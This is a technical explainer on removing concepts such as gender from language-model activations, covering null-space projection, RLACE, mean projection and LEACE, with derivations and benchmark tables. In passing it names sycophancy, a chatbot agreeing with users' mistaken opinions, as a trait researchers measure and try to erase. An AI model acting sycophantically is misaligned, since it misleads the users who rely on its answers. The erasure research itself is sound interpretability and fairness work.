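# Graded and Hard Removal of Concepts from Model Activations

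## Concepts in activations and what removing one means

Concept removal, or concept erasure, is a family of techniques for editing a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes from an input. The goal is to reduce the information they carry about one attribute, such as the gender of the person a text describes, while otherwise changing them as little as possible. Fairness researchers use it to try to stop a classifier from basing its output on a protected attribute. In interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, researchers remove an attribute and see what the model then gets wrong, which gives evidence of what it relied on. The edits are plain linear algebra, and most of it can be pictured with points on a sheet of paper.

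### Activations, variance and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In the base version of BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the early research on removal, the list has 768 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to the list it received. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running total as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. An edit at one layer therefore changes the input of every later layer. Later layers can also restore information that an edit deleted, for instance by copying it from other tokens.

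The running example comes from *Bias in Bios*, in which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that predict a person's occupation from an online biography. According to *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019), the dataset contains 397,340 biographies from a public web crawl, each labeled with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender. Gender and occupation are correlated in the data, with journalists split almost evenly between the genders and dietitians about thirteen to one. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that bias remained after they removed names and pronouns from the text, because other words act as proxies for gender. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) instead removed gender from one BERT activation per biography and checked whether a classifier could still predict the profession.

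Suppose an activation had only two coordinates. The horizontal one represents occupation, with legal vocabulary on the left and medical vocabulary on the right, and the vertical one represents gender. Half the biographies describe women and have an average vertical coordinate of +1, and the other half describe men and average −1. Within each group, the vertical coordinate has a variance of 1. The horizontal coordinate has a variance of 8 and, for now, is unrelated to gender.

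The covariance matrix summarizes this cloud of points. It is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over all activations x, where μ is their mean. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. Here the rows are (8, 0) and (0, 2). The 2 is the sum of a variance of 1 within each group and 1 from the gap between the group means. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that pooled covariance equals the average within-group covariance plus pq·δδᵀ, where p and q are the shares of the two groups and δ is the difference between their means. In this example, the gap contributes ½ · ½ · 2² = 1. Without subtracting the mean, the same calculation gives the second-moment matrix R, in which the average activation also counts as variation.

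An eigenvector of the covariance matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the data along that direction. The eigenvectors, ordered by variance, are the principal components. In the picture, they are the two axes, with eigenvalues 8 and 2.

A projection matrix P maps the space onto fewer dimensions, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so P² = P. Multiplying x by I − uuᵀ removes the direction of a unit vector u, because it subtracts uuᵀx, the part of x that lies along u. If u points straight up, a biography at (4, 1) moves to (4, 0). This is an orthogonal projection, which moves every point perpendicularly onto the horizontal axis. An oblique projection moves points onto the axis at a slant.

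In real biographies, gender and occupation are often correlated. Suppose the women in the sample lean toward the medical side, so that the group averages sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while the total variances stay at 8 and 2. The two coordinates then have a covariance of 1. The main eigenvector tilts only about nine degrees from the horizontal, yet the line between the group averages runs at 45 degrees, which is also the direction of the cross-covariance between the activations and the gender labels. Flattening the vertical axis no longer hides gender, because the women's average is still +1 on the occupation axis and the men's is still −1.

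*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example of this, a toy language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Deleting the axis for grammatical number would not make number unpredictable, because it can still be inferred from the verb. The edit would also have to erase the verb's identity.

### Why directions, and where the picture fails

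The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite word vectors from 2013, in which the step from "king" to "queen" nearly matched the step from "man" to "woman". Later studies reported linear representations of sentiment, political perspective and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A linear concept is convenient to work with because the dot product of an activation with the concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and multiplying the activation by a single matrix can weaken the concept.

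Concepts with more than two values generally need more than one direction. Two gender labels need one dimension, since the averages of two groups define a line, while 28 professions can take up to 27. The set of directions that together carry a concept is called the concept subspace.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version is false, because language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers along a spiral. Evidence for the weak version from one concept, model and layer does not carry over to others. Even "gender" means different things in different experiments. One study swaps "king" for "queen", while another examines gender bias in a sentence about a nurse. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation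 that holds in some settings, which seems fair.

Models may encode more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so deleting one also removes part of the others that overlap with it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples may pick up other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept. There may also be no single correct subspace for a concept. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) used two methods to locate gender in BERT's representations of biographies and found two different subspaces, each containing all of the gender information.

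### Which directions, and how strongly

Linear removal requires choosing which directions to change and how much of each to remove. Comparisons between methods often don't separate these two choices.

Directions can come from variance alone. Principal-component removal uses no labels and deletes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A conceptor C uses the same eigenvectors but scales them by degrees, multiplying a direction with variance r by r/(r + λ), where λ is an adjustable constant. It therefore best preserves the directions along which the data vary most. Removal uses the complement, I − C, which multiplies the same direction by λ/(r + λ) and so shrinks the high-variance directions most.

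Other methods use labels to choose what to remove. Null-space projection trains a classifier to predict gender and deletes the direction the classifier relies on, repeating as needed. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest edit that reduces the cross-covariance between activations and labels to zero. Partial LEACE applies only a fraction β of that edit.

The table shows what each method does to the biography at (4, 1) in the simplified case where gender and occupation are unrelated.

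| Method | Directions chosen by | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal-component removal (top one) | variance | full | (0, 1) |
| Conceptor complement I − C, λ = 2 | variance | by degrees | (0.8, 0.5) |
| Null-space projection | labels | full | (4, 0) |
| LEACE | labels | full | (4, 0) |
| Partial LEACE, β = ½ | labels | by degrees | (4, 0.5) |

Variance is a bad guide to what should be removed in this sample. Principal-component removal erases occupation and leaves gender unchanged, and the conceptor's complement shrinks occupation to a fifth but only halves gender. Fitting the conceptor on texts that differ mainly in the concept fixes this. If the fitting texts had an occupation variance of 0.5 instead of 8, the complement, with the same λ, would move the biography to (3.2, 0.5). *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach,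 using 100 pairs of contrasting sentences for each concept. Labels therefore affect variance-based methods through the choice of texts, though the formula itself doesn't use them.

The usual argument for graded weights is that a hard cutoff is arbitrary. *A conceptor by any other name*, a LessWrong post, uses 275 activation vectors, each representing a character a chatbot might play, such as a pirate or an accountant. Treating the top ten principal components as the "persona" subspace implies that the tenth is essential and the eleventh irrelevant. Graded weights avoid that assumption, but they don't show whether the directions are related to personas, which is a question about the choice of directions.

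Conceptors and LEACE differ both in which directions they act on and in how strongly they suppress them. If a conceptor does less damage than LEACE, the reason may be its weaker suppression or its different directions. Comparing LEACE with partial LEACE varies only the strength. Comparing principal-component removal with a conceptor fitted on the same texts varies almost only the strength.

### What to measure

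One test of an edit is whether it changed the behavior that prompted it. For the biographies, the usual measure is the gap in true positive rates between men and women. If a classifier recognizes 80 percent of the male surgeons as surgeons and 60 percent of the female ones, the gap for that profession is 20 points, and successful removal should narrow it. For a chatbot, the corresponding measure might be how often it agrees with a user's mistaken opinion.

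Damage is the loss of anything other than the target concept. Here it is measured as lost accuracy at predicting professions. That accuracy has a floor of about 30 percent, because a classifier could always answer "professor", and *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that professors make up that share of the data. For a language model, researchers check how well it still predicts words. Since almost any edit hurts a network somewhat, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a control in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) that deletes the same number of directions at random. Only harm beyond that control is evidence that the chosen directions mattered.

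The last quantity, leakage, is measured with a probe, a classifier (often linear) trained to predict a concept from activations. Leakage is the margin by which a new probe beats the majority-class guess after removal. *Obliviator* reports that men account for 53.7 percent of the biographies, so a gender probe that scores 60 percent on edited activations shows a leakage of 6.3 points. The probe must be trained after the edit, because an old one still relies on the deleted direction and would fail even if gender could easily be predicted from other directions.

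The result also depends on which texts and probes are used in the test. Naowarat and colleagues use three separate portions of the data to fit the removal, train the probe and score it. The standard target is linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that an edit achieves this on the texts used for fitting, but not necessarily on new ones. Even when no linear probe can predict the concept, a nonlinear probe may still do so.

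### A concept can be present without being in use

Measurements of behavior and leakage can lead to different conclusions about how fully a concept has been removed, because the model's later layers have fixed weights, while a probe is trained to find the weights that work best on the edited activations.

Take a fixed classifier that labels a biography "surgeon" when the horizontal coordinate minus twice the vertical one exceeds 2.5. A woman at (4, 1) scores 2 and misses out, while a man at (4, −1) scores 6 and gets the label. Halve the vertical coordinate and the scores become 3 and 5, so both now qualify. Gender no longer affects the decision for these two people. Yet a new linear probe can read it exactly as well as before: the edit halved the distance between the groups and the scatter within them alike, and the probe need only double its weight. (A training penalty on large weights would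 cost it a little.)

Full deletion can produce the same disagreement in another way. In the tilted version of the picture, a probe still recovers some gender information from occupation, though the classifier has lost the coordinate it was using. Networks may also hold spare copies of a concept that no later layer uses. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding functional if the model uses it and spurious if a probe can use it but the model does not.

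Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's final layer contains information the model doesn't use at that point, perhaps because an earlier layer has already processed it. A linear probe on the final layer predicted with 85 percent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. After this information was deleted, BERT still predicted words with 94 percent accuracy. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a newer model, Qwen3 14B. The category a word belongs to was often reasonably easy to decode, but edits along the decoded directions only weakly affected the model's predictions.

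Evidence that a model uses a concept therefore has to come from an intervention. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a test that Elazar and colleagues devised. Researchers check that the concept is present, remove it, and see whether performance falls by more than it does after a random deletion of equal size. They then explicitly restore the concept to see whether performance recovers. If it does not, the edit probably removed other information too.

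The inference is safer in the opposite direction, since a model cannot use information that its activations no longer contain. But a failed linear probe does not establish that the information is gone, because the layers after the edit are nonlinear and may extract what a linear probe cannot.

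## Removing a subspace completely: null-space projection

The simplest hard removal is the orthogonal projection from the biography picture. For a direction u of length 1, it turns an activation x into

x′ = x − u(u·x) = (I − uuᵀ)x.

The new activation has no component along u, because u·x′ = u·x − (u·u)(u·x) = 0. The component of x perpendicular to u stays the same, and x′ is the closest point to x that has no component along u. The edit is irreversible, since activations that differ only along u all map to the same point.

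Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues prove in *Null It Out* (2020) that projection shrinks the distance between two activations by no more than the difference between their components along u. If two biographies have the same gender component, their activations stay exactly as far apart as before.

If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular directions of length 1, then x′ = x − UUᵀx removes those directions from an activation x. If the directions are not perpendicular, subtracting each component separately removes their shared part twice. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) span the plane, so removing both should send every point to the origin, but subtracting the two components of the point (1, 0) separately gives (−0.36, −0.48). To avoid this, one can first find perpendicular directions that span the same subspace and remove those instead. Removing a k-dimensional subspace from d-dimensional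 activations leaves them varying along at most d − k dimensions.

### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel and colleagues take the directions from classifiers. A linear classifier for gender computes w·x + b and picks a label by the sign of the result. The activations with w·x = 0 form the null space of w, and on them the score is always b, whatever the text was about. Projecting every activation onto that null space makes the classifier useless. Another classifier may still work, so their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), repeats the step:

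1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, and take its weights w.
2. Multiply every activation by I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw).
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and delete its direction as well.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than the majority guess. Elazar and colleagues stopped within one percentage point of it.
5. Multiply the projections together to get a single matrix P for use on new texts.

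The product of the projections is itself a projection here, though not in general, because each round's weights are perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Gradient training changes the weights by adding multiples of the training activations. After the first round, those activations have no component along the first w, so weights that start at zero never gain a component along it. Each round therefore removes a direction that was still there, and n rounds remove n dimensions. With more than two classes, the classifier has one weight vector per class, so a single round can remove as many directions as there are classes.

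On the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 gender classifiers in succession on BERT activations, each using a single, randomly chosen profession, because gender can be predictable among nurses even when it is unpredictable in the dataset as a whole. The gap in true positive rates between men and women, measured as a root mean square over professions, fell from 0.184 to 0.095. Profession accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

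INLP is still in use. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies the same projection and stopping rule to a table of scores, to check whether one linear factor explains a trend across training checkpoints.

### Rounds as a strength setting

INLP gives each direction a gain of 0 or 1, so it cannot partly weaken one. A researcher can still stop early, and Ravfogel and colleagues recommend treating the number of rounds as a trade-off. They tested this on a tweet sentiment classifier, removing information about whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. In the most skewed version of the data, 80 percent of the happy tweets came from writers of African American English. The first 180 rounds narrowed the gap between the two groups considerably with little loss of accuracy. After that, both the gap and accuracy fell faster.

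With this setting, later rounds may remove something other than the concept. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) examined a puzzling result from the original INLP experiments on GloVe word vectors. Thirty-five rounds of gender removal had raised the vectors' correlation with human judgments of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the gain came between rounds 8 and 14, when classifiers could already barely predict gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reached 0.478 on average with one targeted projection followed by 34 random ones, and 0.447 with random projections alone. The improvement therefore came mostly from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender.

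### Why the best predictor is the wrong direction to delete

The tilted version of the biography picture, with group averages at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), shows why INLP needs so many rounds. Within each group, the variance is 7 along the occupation axis and 1 along the gender axis. The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by the gap between the group averages on that coordinate, divided by the variance there, so its weights are proportional to (1, 7). This classifier labels 86 percent of people correctly if both groups have bell-shaped distributions.

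Deleting the direction (1, 7) leaves only the direction (7, −1). The group averages along it are still +0.85 and −0.85, and a new classifier predicts gender correctly 63 percent of the time. A second round removes gender completely, but it also removes occupation because the example has only two dimensions.

Deleting the direction (1, 1), which runs between the two averages, works in one step. Both averages move to the origin, and a new classifier gets 50 percent accuracy. The remaining coordinate still has a correlation of 0.875 with occupation.

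*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel et al., 2022) gives the general explanation. The direction that best predicts a concept is generally different from the direction whose deletion best hides it. This is a theorem for least-squares regression. If the rows of X are centered activations and y holds the labels, the best predictor is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which discounts noisy directions. The direction whose deletion harms prediction most is the cross-covariance, Xᵀy, which does not discount them. INLP deletes the predictive direction, so it can use more dimensions than necessary. INLP is optimal for some other objectives, such as finding the directions with the greatest covariance with the labels. For classification, the evidence is experimental. Deleting one well-chosen direction was enough in every test, while INLP needed to delete more.

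Support vector machines, the classifiers in many INLP experiments, have a further weakness. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that they set their boundary using the points on the outer edge of each group. Most points may have no influence on w, so the two groups can still be mostly separate after the projection.

Their alternative, mean projection, removes the difference between the class averages, or n − 1 such differences for n classes. The averages then coincide, which defeats any linear classifier on the fitting data. On GloVe vectors with three gender classes, where chance is about 33 percent, one pass of mean projection reduced accuracy to 34 percent, while INLP took 12 rounds to reach 35 percent. Mean projection also changed only 8 of the 120 nearest neighbors of randomly chosen words, compared with 43 for INLP.

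Outliers can pull an average away from most of its group, so mean projection can fail on skewed data. It also did not outperform INLP in every test. On BERT representations of biographies, one mean projection per profession cut the gap between men and women by 52 percent, while INLP cut it by 64 percent with 300 rounds. Accuracy at predicting professions was about the same.

### Searching for the direction with an adversary

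Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches directly for the best subspace to remove. It trains a classifier to minimize prediction error and a fixed-rank projection to maximize that error, alternating small updates to each.

Projections are awkward to optimize over because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger set, the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. These eigenvalues are gains, so the search passes through graded operators as it moves toward a hard one. In the GloVe experiment, the search ended close to a true projection.

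The table shows results for biographies encoded with BERT, after reducing the activations to 300 dimensions. Always guessing the majority gender would be correct 53.5 percent of the time.

| Edit | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 79.1 | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 | 0.099 |
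| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 | 0.109 |
| RLACE, 100 directions | 52.8 | 77.3 | 0.102 |

RLACE eliminated linear leakage by removing one direction, whereas INLP had to remove about a hundred. RLACE lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 7.2 for INLP. Increasing RLACE's rank from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points and narrowed the gap slightly, though there was no linear leakage left to remove. Rank can therefore still act as a strength setting for damage and behavior after it stops affecting leakage.

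In tests on newer chat models, INLP also deleted many more directions than LEACE without lowering probe accuracy further. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) removed seven traits, including sycophancy, from the activations of two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. New probes had an average accuracy of 89.3 percent before removal, where chance is 50. Accuracy fell to 66.3 percent after LEACE deleted one direction and to 66.9 percent after INLP deleted twenty. Deleting twenty random directions made almost no difference. Neither method reached chance on new examples, perhaps because each had only 120 examples to learn from.

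### The number of rounds is not a concept's dimension

The original INLP paper concluded that gender in word vectors occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions, but RLACE hid it by deleting a single direction. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that the number of erasure rounds can change even when the information in the activations stays the same.

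In their construction, the sign of a number S determines the label, and N is unrelated noise. If the activation is (S, N), INLP deletes the first coordinate and stops after one round. If the activation is instead (S + N, N), the classifier has to subtract the second coordinate from the first to recover S, so its weights are (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves S + 2N, from which a new classifier can still guess the label correctly about 65 percent of the time. INLP therefore needs a second round, although deleting only the first coordinate would have left pure noise.

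In simulations with large samples, a related procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs on the unmixed data, but took at least two rounds in all 20 runs on each mixture. This limits the use of the number of rounds as a strength setting, because ten rounds at one layer need not be comparable to ten at another. It also weakens any claim that a concept is "distributed" if the evidence is that INLP took many rounds to remove it.

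### Amnesic probing with fewer deletions

Unnecessary deletions are a particular problem in amnesic probing, the remove-and-restore test of whether a model uses a concept. In the original experiments, Elazar and colleagues deleted 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove fine-grained part-of-speech information, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94 to 12 percent. Deleting 585 random directions lowered it only to 56 percent, so they concluded that BERT used part of speech to predict words.

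Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the test in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). They compared three removal methods on three properties: a word's grammatical role in the sentence (41 classes), its fine-grained part of speech (45) and its coarse part of speech (12). They measured word-prediction accuracy after each removal, after the random control, and after restoring the correct labels and retraining the output layer. Accuracy without any edit was 94.1 percent.

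| Property | Method | Directions | After removal (%) | After random deletion (%) | Labels restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 96.6 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 92.2 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 96.8 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
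| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 96.6 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 96.8 |

With mean projection and LEACE, random deletion is almost harmless, while targeted deletion lowers scores by 4 to 29 points. This is good evidence that BERT's word predictions depend on all three properties, though much less than the collapse under INLP suggested. Most of the loss from removing coarse part of speech was on determiners, conjunctions and pronouns. Restored scores can exceed the original because the output layer gets extra training. Elazar and colleagues saw a gain of 3 to 4 points from adding labels even when nothing was removed, so scores near 97 percent mean nearly full recovery.

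Random deletion did more harm than INLP for two of the properties. This would usually be read as a null result, but the comparison is not entirely fair. INLP's 779 directions for grammatical role overlapped, so the edited activations still varied along about 110 dimensions, while the control deleted everything because 779 random directions span all 768 dimensions. The number of directions also varied between studies. Fine part of speech took 585 in the original and 765 in the repetition, which lowered the random control from 56 to 5 percent.

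The narrower methods, mean projection and LEACE, were also imperfect. After either one, new probes for grammatical role and fine part of speech still beat the majority guess by about 3 points, whereas after INLP they fell below it. The table's numbers come from single runs. Barez and colleagues still define amnesic probing as projecting out a probe's direction, and they warn that imperfect erasure confounds the causal conclusions.

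### Five ways to estimate the subspace

In May 2026, Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the subspace. Two use classifiers, namely logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. Logistic regression matches one round of INLP, while linear discriminant analysis finds directions that separate the classes well relative to the scatter within each class. The other three use class averages or cross-covariance: the principal components of the class averages, the cross-covariance itself, and LEACE.

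For each subspace, they measured how well probes predict the concept and a second concept, both from the subspace alone and from what remains after its deletion. The table gives three of these four measurements for BERT's activations on biographies, with gender as the concept and profession as the second. On the unedited activations, probes predicted gender with 99.1 percent accuracy and profession with 74.7 percent.

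| Estimator | Gender, from the subspace (%) | Gender, after deletion (%) | Profession, after deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 74.5 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 74.7 |
| Principal components of averages | 99.2 | 58.2 | 69.5 |
| Cross-covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 73.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 73.5 |

All five subspaces contain nearly all the gender information, but deleting the two classifier-based ones barely affects how well a new probe predicts gender. Deleting a direction that predicts a concept almost perfectly can therefore leave most of the information about that concept in the activations.

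Removing profession had larger side effects. After the classifier-based subspaces were deleted, probes still identified about 63 percent of professions, and gender accuracy stayed at 99 percent. The other three brought profession accuracy down to the 30 percent floor but lowered gender accuracy to about 85 percent. Because gender and profession are correlated, the average activations for nurses and surgeons differ partly in gender, so deleting the differences between professions also removes some gender information.

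Naowarat and colleagues also tested using rank to set the strength of removal in HuBERT, a speech model whose activations have 768 dimensions. They used LEACE to estimate a subspace for speaker identity from 1,172 people, then tested it on 40 others. Before any deletion, probes identified the speaker 80 percent of the time and misidentified 12.2 percent of speech sounds.

| Dimensions deleted | Speaker accuracy (%) | Speech-sound errors (%) |
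|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.7 | 12.4 |
| 200 | 15.4 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 3.7 | 36.6 |

Random guessing would identify the speaker 2.7 percent of the time. Removing the first 200 dimensions eliminates most of the speaker information and raises the error rate for speech sounds by one point. Increasing the number of removed dimensions from 500 to 700 lowers speaker accuracy by only about 3 points but more than doubles the error rate for speech sounds.

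## Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE)

*LEACE* (Belrose et al.) proves when a deletion is enough to hide a concept and gives a formula for the smallest edit that meets that condition. Mean projection and RLACE both hid gender by deleting a single direction, but neither came with such a proof.

### When a linear predictor cannot beat a constant

Let Z = 1 for biographies of women and Z = 0 for biographies of men. A linear predictor computes a score w·x + b from an activation x, and a loss function turns each score and its correct label into a penalty. Activations linearly guard the concept Z if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor, which gives every biography the same score. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two scores is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy,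 the loss that logistic regression minimizes.

The theorem is that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

Suppose women and men have the same mean activation. Because the score is linear, each group's average score is the score of its mean activation, so both groups have the same average score, c. The penalty is convex, so giving everyone the score c cannot raise the average penalty for either group. The constant c therefore does at least as well as the predictor, whatever its weights.

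Conversely, if no linear predictor beats the best constant, the covariance between x and Z must be zero. If a share p of the biographies describe women, the best constant under cross-entropy assigns everyone a probability of p. This constant is the linear predictor with w = 0. The gradient of its average loss with respect to w is the average of (p − Z)x, which equals −Cov(x, Z). If this covariance were not zero, moving w slightly in its direction would lower the loss and beat the constant.

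The covariance and the class means are linked by a short calculation:

Cov(x, Z) = E[xZ] − E[x]E[Z] = p(E[x | Z = 1] − E[x]) = p(1 − p)δ,

where δ is the difference between the two class means. The covariance is zero exactly when the means coincide. With more than two classes, each class has its own 0-or-1 label, and EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, shows that the same formula gives each column of the cross-covariance matrix Σxz. That matrix is zero exactly when all the class means are equal.

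The theorem covers convex losses, and accuracy is not one. Suppose women's activations on some axis are −1 three quarters of the time and +3 otherwise, while men's are +1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both means are zero, yet the rule "negative means woman" is right 75 percent of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its best weights are zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a logistic regression probe must fail on the texts used to fit the erasure, so its failure there is no evidence of how it would perform on new texts.

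Equal means in the whole population also don't imply equal means within each profession. Suppose there are only surgeons and nurses, with mean activations s and n, and that women and men in the same profession have the same mean. If the share of surgeons is a among women and b among men, the overall means of women and men differ by (a − b)(s − n). When a and b differ, the overall means can only be equal if s = n, which would leave no linear signal for profession. Removing gender from the whole population must therefore either destroy that signal or leave gender linearly predictable within at least one profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves this for any two associated binary labels. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, this within-group leakage remained after LEACE in all four vision models.

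### Deriving the smallest edit

An affine edit replaces x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. The covariance between the edited activations and the labels is PΣxz, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣxz = 0. Many edits meet this condition, including mean projection and replacing every activation with the same vector. Among these, LEACE picks the edit with the smallest average squared distance between x and Px + b.

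The requirement applies to every direction that covaries with the concept, however weakly. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme example where the "concept" is an entire second embedding. This second embedding covaries with every direction of the first, sometimes only slightly, so the only permitted matrix is P = 0 and LEACE erases everything. Erasing a categorical concept such as gender or profession removes far fewer dimensions.

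To find the smallest edit, LEACE first subtracts the overall mean μ from the activations and whitens them by multiplying by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix. Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so the new coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. LEACE then rotates the axes so that the first few span the columns of WΣxz, the whitened directions that covary with the labels. With two classes, there is only one such direction.

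Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, and so is each edited coordinate. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average squared change in a coordinate is just the sum of the squared changes in its weights. The guardedness condition forces the weights on the label-related directions to zero. The cheapest way to comply is to leave all the other weights alone. Undoing the whitening then gives the LEACE formula

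r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣxz.

This argument applies to each coordinate separately, so the same edit is best even if errors in some coordinates matter more than errors in others. LEACE therefore minimizes every squared distance that comes from an inner product, including the ordinary one.

For two classes, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

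LEACE combines the two directions compared in the previous section. The vector Σ⁻¹δ gives the weights of the best least-squares predictor, the kind of direction that INLP deletes, while mean projection deletes δ. LEACE uses the predictor to determine how much to subtract along δ. In the tilted biography picture, the predictor's weights are proportional to (1, 7) and δ points along (1, 1). LEACE moves the biography at (4, 1) to (2.625, −0.375), which is on the same line that INLP's first projection maps points to. INLP leaves the group averages apart because it moves points perpendicularly onto that line, while LEACE moves them parallel to δ and so brings both averages to the origin.

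LEACE is thus an oblique projection. Earlier methods used orthogonal projection because it moves each point to the nearest point in a given subspace. But guardedness determines only which directions the edit must delete, not the subspace where the points end up, so LEACE can project onto a subspace that keeps the edit small.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which deletes the same directions as LEACE but chooses the final subspace to preserve the activations' covariance with a task, such as predicting professions. This may be more useful than keeping the edit small. The choice of subspace makes no difference to a new linear classifier trained without a penalty on large weights, because two projections that delete the same directions keep the same information in different coordinates, and the classifier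 can adjust its weights accordingly. This would explain why Naowarat and colleagues got identical probe scores after deleting the cross-covariance and LEACE subspaces. The choice matters when the later layers have fixed weights, as they do inside a language model.

### A worked example with two features

Take two classes of equal size, with an overall mean of zero, a covariance matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and δ = (2, 0), so the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second feature has the same mean in both classes but is correlated with the first.

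Any edit that achieves guardedness must send δ to zero, so its output cannot depend on x₁. With the overall mean held at zero, every edited point has the form (ax₂, cx₂) for some numbers a and c. The average squared edit is

E[(x₁ − ax₂)²] + E[(x₂ − cx₂)²] = (2 − 2a + 2a²) + 2(1 − c)².

This is smallest, at 1.5, when c = 1 and a = ½, so LEACE replaces x₁ with x₂/2 and leaves x₂ unchanged. Orthogonal projection sets x₁ to zero (a = 0), which raises the value to 2. The replacement x₂/2 is the least-squares linear prediction of x₁ from x₂.

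The general formula gives the same result. Whitening moves the point (2, 2) to about (1.15, 1.15). The whitened class difference points along (1.58, −0.42), and removing the component in that direction leaves (0.37, 1.37). Undoing the whitening gives (1, 2).

| Edit | Result for (x₁, x₂) | Average squared edit | Class means afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everything with the mean | (0, 0) | 4.0 | equal |
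| Orthogonal projection along δ | (0, x₂) | 2.0 | equal |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | equal |
| Delete the best predictor's direction | ((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, 2(x₁ + 2x₂)/5) | 1.2 | (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4) |
| Shift each class by half of δ | (x₁ − 1, x₂) or (x₁ + 1, x₂) | 1.0 | equal |

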